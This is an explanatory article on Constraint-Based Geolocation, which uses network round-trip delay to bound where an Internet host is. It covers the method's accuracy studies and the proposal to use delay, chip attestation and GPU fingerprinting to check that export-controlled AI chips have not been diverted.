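# Constraint-Based Geolocation and the use of network delay to verify where AI chips are

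## How Constraint-Based Geolocation turns delay into a location

Constraint-Based Geolocation (CBG) estimates where a computer on the Internet is from the time that messages take to travel to it and back. Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004) introduced it in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* and published the journal version under the same title in 2006. They had in mind advertisers, media companies and online shops that want to know roughly where a customer is. Since 2024, policy researchers have proposed also using these delays to check that nobody has moved export-controlled AI chips to a restricted country.

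A host is any computer connected to the Internet. The target is the host (or chip) whose location is in question, and a landmark is a computer at a known location that exchanges timed messages with it. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time between sending a message and receiving the reply. One machine measures both times on its own clock, so the two machines' clocks don't need to be synchronized.

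### How far a message can get in a millisecond

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, but more slowly in glass. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, put the refractive index of fused silica at 1.45 to 1.55, so light in ordinary optical fibre travels at roughly two thirds of its vacuum speed, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice, so each millisecond of RTT allows at most about 100 km between the two ends, measured as great-circle distance, the shortest route over the Earth's surface.

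The 100 km rule is rounded from about 103 km, the allowance at a refractive index of 1.45. The rule does not apply to hollow-core fibre, where light travels mostly through air and the allowance rises towards 150 km per millisecond. Cho and colleagues judged in 2024 that hollow-core fibre was not yet usable over long distances.

Real messages are slower than this. Cables follow practical routes rather than great circles, and Internet providers choose paths for capacity more than for speed. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* that the resulting detours can add thousands of kilometres. Gueye and colleagues split the delay on a given path into two parts. The fixed part is the travel time, the time needed to put the message on the wire and the least time each router takes to process it. The varying part comes mostly from queues at busy routers. Repeating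 the measurement and keeping the smallest value removes much of the varying part but none of the fixed part.

CBG depends on the fact that all of these effects can only add time. An RTT therefore sets a maximum distance to the target but no minimum. An RTT of 5 ms over fibre proves that the target is within about 500 km, while an RTT of 80 ms could come from a target on another continent or from a nearby one with a bad connection.

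The gap between the maximum distance implied by a delay and the true distance varies from path to path. Cho and colleagues divided distance by travel time for each pair among 780 "anchors", well-connected machines in the public measurement network RIPE Atlas that continuously time messages to one another. The fastest speed was 153 km per millisecond, about three quarters of the limit for fibre.

### Matching delay patterns: GeoPing

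*An Investigation of Geographic Mapping Techniques for Internet Hosts* (Padmanabhan and Subramanian, 2001) describes the closest earlier method, GeoPing, which compares a host's delays with those of known servers rather than converting them into distances. Padmanabhan and Subramanian used 14 measuring machines across the United States and 265 university web servers whose locations they knew. For each server, they recorded the minimum delay from each machine over several samples; the minimum generally settled after 10 to 15. To locate a new host, GeoPing measures its delays from the same 14 machines, finds the server with the nearest list of delays (treating each list as a point in 14-dimensional space) and returns that server's location.

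GeoPing can therefore return only the location of a machine already in its table. If the nearest such machine is 400 km from the target, the estimate will be off by at least 400 km.

Padmanabhan and Subramanian stopped there because they concluded that the relationship between delay and distance was too loose for a precise mathematical model. In their measurements from Seattle, more than 90% of the hosts with delays under 10 ms lay within 300 km. Above 40 ms, a distance estimate needed a margin of at least 300 to 400 km to be right 70% of the time. CBG avoids this problem by using delay only to set an upper limit on the distance. Upper limits from several landmarks can together identify any place on the map, even one with no known machine.

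### Fitting the bestline

The 100 km rule alone gives only loose upper limits on distance. CBG tightens them by measuring how fast the network around each landmark actually is.

The landmarks first measure the delays among themselves. Since their positions are known, each landmark $i$ ends up with a scatter of points, one for every other landmark $j$: the distance $g_{ij}$ on the horizontal axis and the delay $d_{ij}$ on the vertical axis. Two lines matter on this plot. The baseline, $y = mx$ with $m$ = 0.01 ms of RTT per kilometre, is the physical limit for fibre, and every point lies above it. The bestline, $y = m_i x + b_i$, is the line that comes as close as possible to the points while staying below all of them. Finding it is a small linear programme, an optimisation in which both the quantity to minimise and the conditions are linear:

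$$\min_{m_i,\,b_i}\ \sum_{j\neq i}\left(d_{ij}-m_i g_{ij}-b_i\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{ij}\ge m_i g_{ij}+b_i,\quad b_i\ge 0,\quad m_i\ge m$$

The first condition keeps the line under every point. The second rules out negative delays, and the third rules out a line that implies signals travel faster than light does in fibre. The intercept $b_i$ represents delay that doesn't depend on distance, such as that from a slow access link. The slope $m_i$ represents the delay per unit of distance on the best routes.

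Because there are only two unknowns, two of the points normally determine the solution. Weinberg and colleagues plot the bestline of one RIPE anchor, which touches exactly two measurements and corresponds to 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the speed in fibre. Those two measurements, taken over unusually direct routes, set the conversion from delay to distance for every target this landmark measures. Removing a single neighbour can therefore change the bestline considerably. In the 2004 data, Lisbon supplied one of the points that fixed Porto's bestline. Gueye and colleagues note that without it, Porto's line would have had an intercept of about 5 ms, which is the delay between the two cities.

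The landmarks can repeat these measurements at any time, so the lines can be updated as the network changes, but they do not need constant updating. Cho and colleagues compared the minimum RTTs between RIPE anchors for each hour of one day and found that every pair of hours correlated at 99.5% or more.

### From delay to distance

To convert a delay $d$ to the target into a distance, the landmark reads its bestline backwards:

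$$\hat g = \frac{d-b_i}{m_i}$$

For example, suppose a landmark's bestline has a slope of 0.014 ms/km and an intercept of 2 ms, and the landmark measures an RTT of 16 ms to the target. The bestline gives a distance of (16 − 2) / 0.014 = 1,000 km, while the baseline gives 16 / 0.01 = 1,600 km. The circle drawn with the bestline has about 40% of the area of the circle drawn with the baseline.

The formula gives a negative distance for very short delays, such as an RTT of 1.5 ms to the same landmark. The implementation in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the physical limit instead whenever the RTT is below the intercept, which here would give 150 km.

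A target reached over fibre can be at most 1,600 km away, whatever route the message took. The 1,000 km limit holds only if the route to the target was no better than the best routes in the landmark's calibration data, and a better route is physically possible.

Constraint-Based Geolocation uses the line under the points because the errors go in one direction, towards longer delays. Earlier studies had used least squares, the usual way to draw a trend, to fit an average line through the middle, but that method normally assumes errors in both directions. A point high on the plot represents a slow route, which carries little information about distance. The low points are closest to the delay that distance alone would produce.

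If an average line for the same landmark had a slope of 0.02 ms/km and an intercept of 5 ms, it would convert a 16 ms delay into a distance of 550 km. A target 900 km away on a good route would fall well outside the landmark's circle. Because CBG intersects many circles, a single circle that is too small excludes the target. If each circle independently had a 50% chance of being too small, the chance that ten circles all contained the target would be about one in a thousand.

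Despite this advice, Constraint-Based Data Geolocation, a later tool for locating data held by cloud companies, went back to linear regression, according to *GeoFINDR* (2025), a work on checking where rented cloud servers are. *GeoFINDR* also criticizes the tool for having no rule for circles that do not meet, which it considers likely when delays are unstable.

### Intersecting the circles

Each landmark is now the centre of a circle that should contain the target, so the target should lie where all the circles overlap. Finding a position from distances to several known points is called multilateration. In an example from Weinberg and colleagues, a place within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark is roughly in Belgium.

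A numerical example illustrates the remaining steps. Three landmarks are on a flat map, and all have the same bestline as in the earlier illustration. The target is 780 km east and 420 km north of landmark A.

| Landmark | Position (km east, km north) | RTT to target | Circle's radius | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 0 | 16 ms | 1,000 km | 886 km |
| B | 1,600, 0 | 16 ms | 1,000 km | 921 km |
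| C | 800, 910 | 11.1 ms | 650 km | 490 km |

All three circles have radii larger than the true distances, by between 79 and 160 km. They overlap in a rounded triangle with corners at (800, 600), (640, 280) and (960, 280). This confidence region is the main output of CBG, and its area, about 63,000 km² here, indicates how precise the answer is. If the baseline were used instead of the bestlines, the same three RTTs would give a region of about 1.7 million km², about 27 times as large.

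Gueye and colleagues approximate the region by a polygon. They take the points where two circles cross, keep those that lie inside all the other circles, and join them up. The area follows from the standard formula

$$A=\frac12\sum_n\left(x_n y_{n+1}-x_{n+1}y_n\right)$$

and a similar formula gives the centroid, the polygon's balance point, which serves as the single best guess. Here the polygon is a plain triangle of 51,200 km². It comes out smaller than the true region because it cuts off the bulging sides, a bias that Gueye and colleagues acknowledge. Its centroid is at (800, 387), 39 km from the target. In their own tests the median error was 22 km in Western Europe and 95 km in the United States.

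Real cases involve more circles, such as 41 for a host in Brussels and 94 for one in Lawrence, Kansas. In later implementations, Ye and colleagues search a grid of points on the globe instead of building a polygon, and Weinberg and colleagues exclude oceans, lakes and the polar regions, where a server is unlikely to be.

Some successors to CBG also use a minimum distance. One, Octant, draws a ring around each landmark instead of a disc, on the assumption that a long delay means the target cannot be close. This can make the location estimate more precise in Europe and the United States, but the assumption fails when messages wait in long queues.

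### When a circle is too small

Gueye and colleagues distinguish three cases. If every landmark's distance estimate is too long, as in the table, the region contains the target. They expected this to be the only likely case, given enough landmarks. If every estimate is too short, the circles do not meet and CBG returns no answer. They consider this an advantage, because for many purposes a badly wrong location is worse than none. If some estimates are too long and others too short, the circles may overlap in an area that does not contain the target.

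The mixed case is troublesome because it can produce a wrong location with no sign of error. Suppose landmark C has an excellent route to the target, 490 km away, and measures 7.6 ms instead of 11.1 ms. This is possible because the physical minimum over that distance is 4.9 ms. C's circle shrinks to 400 km, and the overlap becomes a sliver whose nearest edge is 90 km from the target. The sliver covers only about 5,400 km², less than a tenth of the correct region. Because the method treats a smaller region as a more confident estimate, the wrong answer looks better than the right one. A larger error in one landmark can be easier to detect, since at 6 ms C's circle would shrink to 286 km and there would be no overlap at all.

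When all the distances are too short, the circles are certain to have no point in common only if the landmarks surround the target. In that arrangement, any other point on the map is farther from at least one landmark than the target is, and that landmark's circle is too small to reach even the target. If all the landmarks lie to one side, the undersized circles can still overlap short of the target and produce a normal-looking region. Weinberg and colleagues call distant landmarks that all lie in the same direction the hardest situation for methods of this type.

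The 2004 tests give little evidence of how often circles come out too small, because the targets were also used for calibration. Each host took a turn as the target while the rest acted as landmarks, but Gueye and colleagues had already fitted the bestlines using every host in the dataset. The target's own delays were therefore among the points that each line had to stay below, so no landmark could underestimate its distance to the target. This guaranteed that the region would contain the target, as it did for all 42 hosts in Western Europe and all 95 in the United States.

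Ye and colleagues ran CBG on machines that scan the Internet. Over 20 days in August 2026, they timed the scanners' connections to 42 measuring points in 29 countries. They fitted the bestlines only to delays among those points, so the scanners played no part in the calibration. Of the 62,930 scanners that contacted at least three points, 6,818 (11%) had circles with no area common to all of them. The share was 7% for scanners that contacted three or four points and 36% for those that contacted twenty or more. Both figures are roughly what would result if each circle had about a 2% chance of being too small to overlap with all the others.

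They name two typical causes. A scanner's route may be faster than any route in the calibration data, or its address may be "anycast", which means machines in several places share it, so different landmarks measure the delay to different machines. Like Gueye and colleagues, they report no region in these cases rather than enlarge the circles until they overlap. But the circles can still overlap when one is too small, so some of the 56,112 scanners that did receive a region probably lie outside it.

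## How accurate the method is and what degrades it

### The 2004 test

Gueye and colleagues tested CBG on two sets of machines in known positions. The 42 machines in Western Europe had GPS receivers and had sent one another about two packets a minute for ten weeks in the winter of 2002–03. The data for the 95 machines in the United States covered a single day in January 2003. The researchers treated each machine in turn as the target and measured the error as the distance from the region's centroid to the machine's true position.

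| | Western Europe | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error | 22 km | 95 km |
| Mean error | 78 km | 182 km |
| 80th percentile of error | 134 km | 277 km |
| Median error of GeoPing-like methods | about 100 km | about 150 km |
| Share of regions under 1,000 km² | 65% | 25% |
| Area that about 80% of regions stayed below | 10,000 km² | 100,000 km² |

The means are well above the medians because CBG's location estimates were far off for a minority of the machines. A region of 1,000 km² is about the size of a large metropolitan area, while 100,000 km² is slightly larger than Portugal.

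CBG's advantage over the GeoPing-like methods was larger in Europe, probably because the European dataset had fewer landmarks for those methods to choose from. GeoPing did even worse in its original 2001 test, with a median error of 382 km using 14 landmarks, according to CAIDA's *Internet Protocol Address (IP) Geolocation Bibliography*.

Gueye and colleagues also repeated the test with random subsets of the landmarks. In both regions the error stopped falling at about 30 landmarks.

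These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the targets' own delays helped to set the bestlines. Refitting the lines without each target would make an average of up to two circles per target too small, which in some cases would be enough to produce a wrong region or none at all. Gueye and colleagues also advise caution in extending the results to other parts of the Internet, because both sets of machines were in well-connected, geographically continuous networks, where delay follows distance closely.

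### What makes the region too large

Indirect routes are the most general cause of lost accuracy. The bestline allows for the detours on a landmark's best routes, but if the route to the target is less direct than those, the circle is too large. The problem grows with distance. Cho and colleagues cite a finding by Candela and colleagues that once the one-way travel time exceeds 30 ms, factors other than distance probably account for most of that time. Long detours and slow final links are common outside Europe and North America.

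Queues also add noise. Ye and colleagues measured the delay to Internet scanners twice, once when a scanner contacted one of their machines and again immediately afterwards by probing it. The two measurements differed by a median of 2.8 ms, equivalent to as much as 280 km, and about a quarter of the pairs differed by more than 10 ms.

A constant delay near the target, from a slow access link or lasting congestion, is harder to remove because repeating the measurement doesn't help. Suppose the target's access link in the earlier three-landmark example adds 5 ms to every measurement. Each circle's radius grows by 5 / 0.014 = 357 km, and the region expands from about 63,000 km² to about 900,000 km². The centroid stays within 25 km of the target, but only because the landmarks surround it and the extra distances roughly cancel.

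The bestline's intercept can correct for a slow link at the landmark, but not for one that only the target has. In the 2004 data, every machine whose own bestline had a large intercept also had a large region when it was the target. Some American machines had far larger intercepts than the European ones, which helps explain why the American regions were larger.

Some machines with small intercepts had large regions too, and Gueye and colleagues traced several of these to shared paths. If all the messages to a target pass through one city, their delays can locate that city well but give little information about where the target lies beyond it. In the clearest case, Porto's delays from the other landmarks resembled Lisbon's with 5 ms added, which suggests that its traffic passed through the Lisbon area. CBG's region for Porto was centred on Lisbon and covered about 57,000 km², or two thirds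 of Portugal's area. Similarly, the delays to two American machines, in Pullman (Washington) and Bozeman (Montana), resembled Seattle's with 10 and 15 ms added, and route traces confirmed that their traffic went through the Seattle area.

Extra landmarks don't solve this problem if their messages take the same final path. In *Towards IP geolocation using delay and topology measurements* (2006), Katz-Bassett, John and colleagues proposed locating the routers along the route together with the target, so that a router's known position limits where the target can be.

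### Why nearby landmarks matter most

Katz-Bassett and colleagues also found that the error of delay-based methods depends strongly on the distance to the nearest landmark, even when a method combines many landmarks. Later researchers, including the developers of Octant in 2007, built more detailed models of how delay relates to distance. According to Cho and colleagues, such models can help at the scale of cities or provinces. But Katz-Bassett and colleagues found all the models they tried unreliable over longer distances, as did Weinberg and colleagues in 2018.

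Calibration can also go out of date. The 2006 measurements suggested a practical speed limit of four ninths of the speed of light, or 133 km per millisecond, which Ye and colleagues report held for all but 0.04% of the measured paths. Cho and colleagues found a speed of 153 km per millisecond between RIPE Atlas anchors, and they presume the network had improved in the meantime. For a target on a route that fast, a landmark still using the 2006 limit would draw a circle with a radius about 13% too small.

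If nearby landmarks matter most, the difficulty is finding them without knowing where the target is. Hu and colleagues (2012) proposed measuring the delay from every landmark to a few representative addresses in each block of 256, then using only the landmarks closest to those addresses to locate the rest of the block. This assumes that the addresses in a block are physically close together, but Cho and colleagues cite two later studies that found they no longer are. The RIPE IPmap service instead chooses landmarks using prior information about where the target's network operates. In *RIPE IPmap Active Geolocation*, Du, Candela and colleagues found that 80.3% of the service's results were accurate to the city level.

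Hillmann, Stiemert and colleagues tested how much the choice of landmarks affects accuracy in *Modelling of IP Geolocation by use of Latency Measurements* (2020). They located three targets in Europe using ten landmarks, chosen first by their own algorithm and then by a standard one. The errors were 117, 536 and 108 km with their algorithm, and 350, 1,600 and 113 km with the standard one. Their algorithm reduced the first two errors by about two thirds without adding landmarks, though three targets are too few for a general estimate and their method fits a curve rather than a bestline.

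Some researchers had reported much better results than this, including street-level accuracy and the location of millions of addresses within months. In *Replication* (2023), Darwich, Rimlinger and colleagues tried to reproduce both results but could achieve neither with publicly available measuring machines. They did find, as Cho and colleagues report, that a few landmarks near the target are enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres.

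Cho and colleagues examined how many landmarks are needed when the targets could be anywhere. They used 559 servers of VPN services, which relay customers' traffic, and checked only whether each server could be in the country its operator claimed. Fourteen landmarks picked at random gave the same answer as the full pool of 780 in 90% of cases, but reaching 97.5% took 180. Starting with 100 random landmarks and adding others in new places and networks reproduced every answer with about 250. The 2004 finding that improvement levels off at 30 landmarks therefore applies to targets within one well-covered region, not to a worldwide search.

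Coverage is also uneven. Of the 780 anchors, 438 were in Europe and 149 in North America, but only 28 were in South America and 18 in Africa. RIPE Atlas also has thousands of "probes", small devices that volunteers host. These improve precision in Africa and South America, although many have slow connections and their hosts sometimes move them without notice. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Lost in the Prefix* that about 1.5% of probes have a wrong registered position, and that these are concentrated in thinly covered regions such as southern Africa.

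The scanner measurements by Ye and colleagues show how large the regions become when landmarks are few. They describe each region by the radius of a disc with the same area:

| Landmarks that timed the scanner | Scanners with a region | Median radius | Share with a radius of 250 km or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–4 | 24,098 | 7,442 km | 2% |
| 10–19 | 9,838 | 1,039 km | 21% |
| 20 or more | 4,373 | 427 km | 39% |

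A disc with a radius of 7,442 km covers about a third of the Earth. Even the 427 km disc covers about 570,000 km², slightly more than mainland France. These figures measure the size of the region, not the error, because the scanners' true locations were unknown. They also exclude scanners whose circles had no area in common.

Looking up an IP address in a commercial database is often more accurate. Nabi and colleagues found that four databases had median errors of 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. But much of their test data came from RIPE Atlas probes, and Marques and Gasser (2026) point out in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* that database companies could copy the probes' published positions.

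Delay measurements are more useful for showing that a database's listed location is wrong than for finding the right one. Marques and Gasser, who work for the database company IPinfo, checked four databases against the physical limit on how fast signals can travel. On 30 June 2026, the measured delays ruled out the listed position for 2.3% of ordinary (IPv4) addresses in IPinfo's database and for 7.7% to 10.6% in the other three. Positions that passed could still be wrong. Ye and colleagues found that at least one of two databases listed an impossible location for 6% of the scanner addresses they tested, and concluded that their system was better at refuting locations than at finding them.

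### Measurements on rented AI chips

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*) applied the same kind of check to rented GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. They had only a customer's access to the machines. They used the physical limit throughout instead of bestlines, and compared each result with the provider's claimed site and with a set of false sites.

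| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of smallest circle | Distance from claimed site | False sites rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| GPU said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | not given | 9 of 11 |

For the machine said to be in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay tried 48 landmarks at fixed, known positions and obtained delays for 30. The smallest circle corresponds to an RTT of nearly 32 ms, so it narrowed the location to little more than the continent. They report rejecting nine of eleven false sites but list only ten, all of which they excluded except Reykjavik. To distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik, they needed other evidence, including that the machine's address belonged to a Bulgarian network operator.

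The B200 did not answer ordinary pings, so Alpay and Alpay had RIPE Atlas probes around the world send connection requests to an open port on the machine. Of the 169 probes that obtained a delay, one recorded less than a millisecond despite being registered too far away for that to be physically possible, so its registered position must have been wrong. Including it would have left the circles with no common overlap. They discarded it by finding the location consistent with the most probes. The nearest of the remaining 168 measured 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km of that probe.

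The 44 km and 270 km figures measure how well the results agree with the provider's claim, since the machines' positions were not independently known. Rejecting the false sites was a fairly easy test, at least for the Sofia machine, because nine of the ten listed sites were on other continents. The radius of the smallest circle is more informative because it limits how far away the machine could have been, regardless of what the provider claimed.

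Alpay and Alpay attribute the difference between the B200 and the V100 to the density of landmarks around each machine. The total number of landmarks can't explain it, since the two tests used 168 and 167. The shortest delay was 0.79 ms for the B200 and about 3 ms for the V100. A delay of 3 ms could also come from a closer probe with a slow connection, so distance to the nearest landmark may not account for the whole gap. The Sofia test had fewer landmarks and relied on pings, which networks often treat as low priority.

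Bestlines would have made little difference to the B200 result, because 0.79 ms is below many of their intercepts, and in that case an implementation like that of Ye and colleagues uses the physical limit instead. For the Sofia machine, the bestline from the earlier example would have reduced the smallest circle from 3,168 km to about 2,100 km, which is still continental in scale.

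## Checking a chip's location when its owner may not cooperate

A company running smuggled AI chips would have a reason to disguise their network delays, unlike the owners of most of the machines in these tests. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. An exported chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, according to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Policy researchers call it diversion when a chip ends up in a place or with a user that its export authorisation does not allow.

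In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed using network delay to detect chip diversion. Landmarks would check a chip's claimed location by timing its replies, a method known as delay-based or ping-based location verification.

### Why delay rather than GPS or an IP address

GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, while Brass and Aarne expect network delay to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km. They still prefer delay, because a GPS receiver calculates its own position and a regulator would have to trust the result. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and easy to imitate, and they often don't reach the inside of a data centre. The owner can influence IP addresses and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks too. An owner can also tamper with delay, but cannot make a reply arrive sooner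 than physics allows.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Tavenner reports that they compared inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

Brass and Aarne distinguish between locating a chip anywhere in the world and showing that it is not in a restricted country. Locating it requires several landmarks, and an owner who distorts some of the delays can enlarge or shift the estimated region. The exclusion test is narrower and checks only whether the chip replied too quickly to be in a restricted country. One landmark can be enough for this test.

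They estimate that a few dozen landmarks at most would cover the world. Several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, which are closer to restricted countries, each major city or subregion would need its own landmark.

### One check, step by step

The check combines timing with attestation, a chip's proof of its identity by means of a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe essentially the same procedure:

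1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops its clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
4. The landmark converts the RTT into a maximum distance.
5. If every restricted country is farther away than that distance, the chip passes. If not, its location is "not verified".

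The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. Brass and Aarne thought a firmware update could probably add the procedure to existing Nvidia and AMD chips, which already contain security modules. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a related scheme, notes that Nvidia's attestation service covers a chip's firmware and security settings but not its location.

Brass and Aarne illustrate the test with a landmark in Osaka and published average delays between ordinary data centres. They multiply the one-way times, which are half the RTT, by 200 km per millisecond.

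| Location of the chip | One-way time | Approximate true distance from Osaka | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 400 km | 933 km | China ruled out |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 1,360 km | 4,848 km | Not verified |

The nearest point of China, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka, so the Tokyo chip passes by less than 30 km, or about a quarter of a millisecond of RTT. The delays in the example come from ordinary pings, which don't include the time the chip needs to sign the challenge. If signing took longer than this margin, the chip would fail. Using the more exact figure of 103 km instead of the 100 km rule would also eliminate the margin.

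The 933 km circle includes part of North Korea. Brass and Aarne dismiss the possibility that the chip is there because North Korea has so little connection to the global Internet that a chip in the country is very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms.

### Wrongly cleared chips and false alarms

Radio and laser links are faster than ordinary fibre, so Brass and Aarne also consider a stricter test that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no owner can exceed. This raises the allowance from 100 to 150 km per millisecond of RTT. In the Tokyo example, the radius grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km. That area includes Shanghai, so the landmark in Osaka can no longer be used to confirm that the Tokyo chip is outside China.

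Bestlines would make the circles smaller, but they are risky here. Suppose the Osaka landmark used the bestline from the first section's example, with a slope of 0.014 ms/km and an intercept of 2 ms. An RTT of 14 ms would then place the chip within 857 km of Osaka, which rules out China. But light in fibre can travel from Osaka to Shanghai and back in 13.6 ms, so a chip in Shanghai with a nearly perfect connection could pass. The fibre limit would give a radius of 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, and leave the chip unverified.

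An underestimated distance makes one estimate wrong in ordinary geolocation, but in the exclusion test it can clear a diverted chip, leaving investigators no reason to look further. If the maximum distance is calculated from a true physical limit, the only possible error is a false alarm, in which a chip that is where it should be fails the test.

After some informal experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne guessed that the vacuum-speed test might raise a false alarm more than half the time when a chip is where its owner says it is. They suggest that calibrating the landmarks could reduce these false alarms, but any calibration that shrinks the circles below the physical limit could again clear a diverted chip.

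The guess is plausible, because even on the fastest path that Cho and colleagues measured, signals traveled at only about half the speed of light in a vacuum, so the strict test would have doubled the distance. On such a route, a landmark can be used to show that a chip is outside a restricted country only if the country is about twice as far from the landmark as the chip is. On the slower route between Tokyo and Osaka, the ratio is about 3.5.

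Adding landmarks near the chips is therefore a safer remedy than calibration. Brass and Aarne deliberately left Tokyo without a landmark in their example. A Tokyo landmark would be about 1,080 km from the nearest point of China, so a chip there would pass the strict test with any RTT below 7.2 ms.

Near borders, even a local landmark may not be enough. If a restricted country is 100 km away, the reply must arrive within 1 ms to rule it out at fibre speed, or within 0.67 ms at vacuum speed. The quickest reply from the B200 that Alpay and Alpay tested took 0.79 ms, which would meet only the fibre limit.

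Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been diverted and all 1,000 fail the location test. If half of the other chips also fail, 50,500 chips are unverified and only about 2% of those are diverted, so failing the test would be weak evidence of diversion. Investigators might not have to examine each chip separately, because chips in the same data centre share a connection and would mostly pass or fail together. One inspection or one new landmark could settle thousands of cases. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing false alarms as an open research question, since false alarms could disrupt legitimate users' work.

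### What a reply proves

A quick reply with a valid signature proves that the chip's key was within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip or for what purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats those as separate questions, and also notes that the method offers little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

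A slow reply does not show where a chip is. Brass and Aarne cite an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. If a regulator treated a slow reply to a landmark near China as evidence that a chip was outside China, any owner could pass the check by delaying the chip's reply.

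Slow and missing replies must therefore both count as "not verified". O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a restricted location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. This would be awkward for some honest owners, including those who keep their data centres disconnected from the Internet for security.

### Weaknesses and remedies

An owner can add delay, which makes a chip harder to locate. In the exclusion test, added delay only prevents the chip from passing, if the regulator sets a firm time limit. Landmarks close to approved sites make unexplained delays easier to notice.

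An owner might also have a private link much faster than the public Internet. If the link is fibre, its delay can fall below a landmark's bestline but not below the fibre limit. No link of any kind can have a delay below the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

A machine near a landmark might answer in place of a chip that is somewhere else. Forwarding the challenge to the real chip would delay the reply, so the substitution works only if the machine can prove the chip's identity without contacting it. Tying the identity to the chip so that nobody can copy it would prevent this.

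An attacker could also take over a landmark and make it report false times. This is more dangerous in the exclusion test than in CBG, because a single short time can clear a chip. Regulators can secure the landmark servers, keep them out of restricted countries and require several landmarks to agree. O'Gara and colleagues cite a protocol by Sheng and colleagues that still works when some landmarks are compromised. Brass and Aarne also recommend a central registry of each chip's identity, buyer and declared location. A false location would then have to match the registered site, not just fall outside the restricted countries.

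### Why the key matters

In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that timing alone cannot securely verify a device's location. Under standard assumptions, no protocol can do so for a device that has no credential except its position, because several colluding devices in other places can together give the replies that one device at the claimed position would give. The proof allows the colluders to be anywhere that the honest participants are not, as ERCIM News' *Position Based Quantum Cryptography* explains.

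According to *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), the result holds even under the assumption behind most modern encryption, that some mathematical problems are too hard for the colluders to solve. Chandran and colleagues did find protocols that are secure against colluders who can retrieve only a limited amount of the information sent to them, but *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* describes that limit as hard to justify in practice.

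An AI chip with a secret key has a credential besides its position, so the proof doesn't rule out delay-based verification. But if an owner can copy the key to other devices, those devices can act as the colluders in the proof, and timing alone cannot detect them.

Current chips may not protect their keys well enough. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers warn that manufacturers don't typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. This is a serious weakness for export controls, because the attacker may be the chip's owner.

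### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by small physical differences left by manufacturing, so that there is no stored key to extract. A program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint.

A number called the seed changes the conditions of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The verifier records a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip goes on sale. Later, a landmark sends one of these seeds as its challenge and never uses it again, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

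Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100%, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%.

Picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of hundreds of thousands. The test always chose the closest match, so a real system would also need a rule for rejecting chips that are not in the record. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip quickly enough to imitate it.

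Timing is also a difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to find the travel time. If the computing time varies by 1%, the error is 29 ms, or about 2,900 km at the fibre limit. To keep the error below 100 km, the landmark's estimate of the computing time would have to be accurate to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%.

Subtracting the computing time also removes a safeguard. The time taken to process a plain signature can only make a chip seem farther away, but a chip that finishes a fingerprint sooner than expected seems closer than it is and might wrongly pass. Tee and Happel recognize this problem but don't report how much the running time varied.

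Alpay and Alpay built a different fingerprint from the time each processing unit takes to reach the chip's memory. On one GPU it stayed almost constant during six hours at full load, and it perfectly distinguished that GPU from one of a different model. This is an easier test than telling 24 H200s apart.

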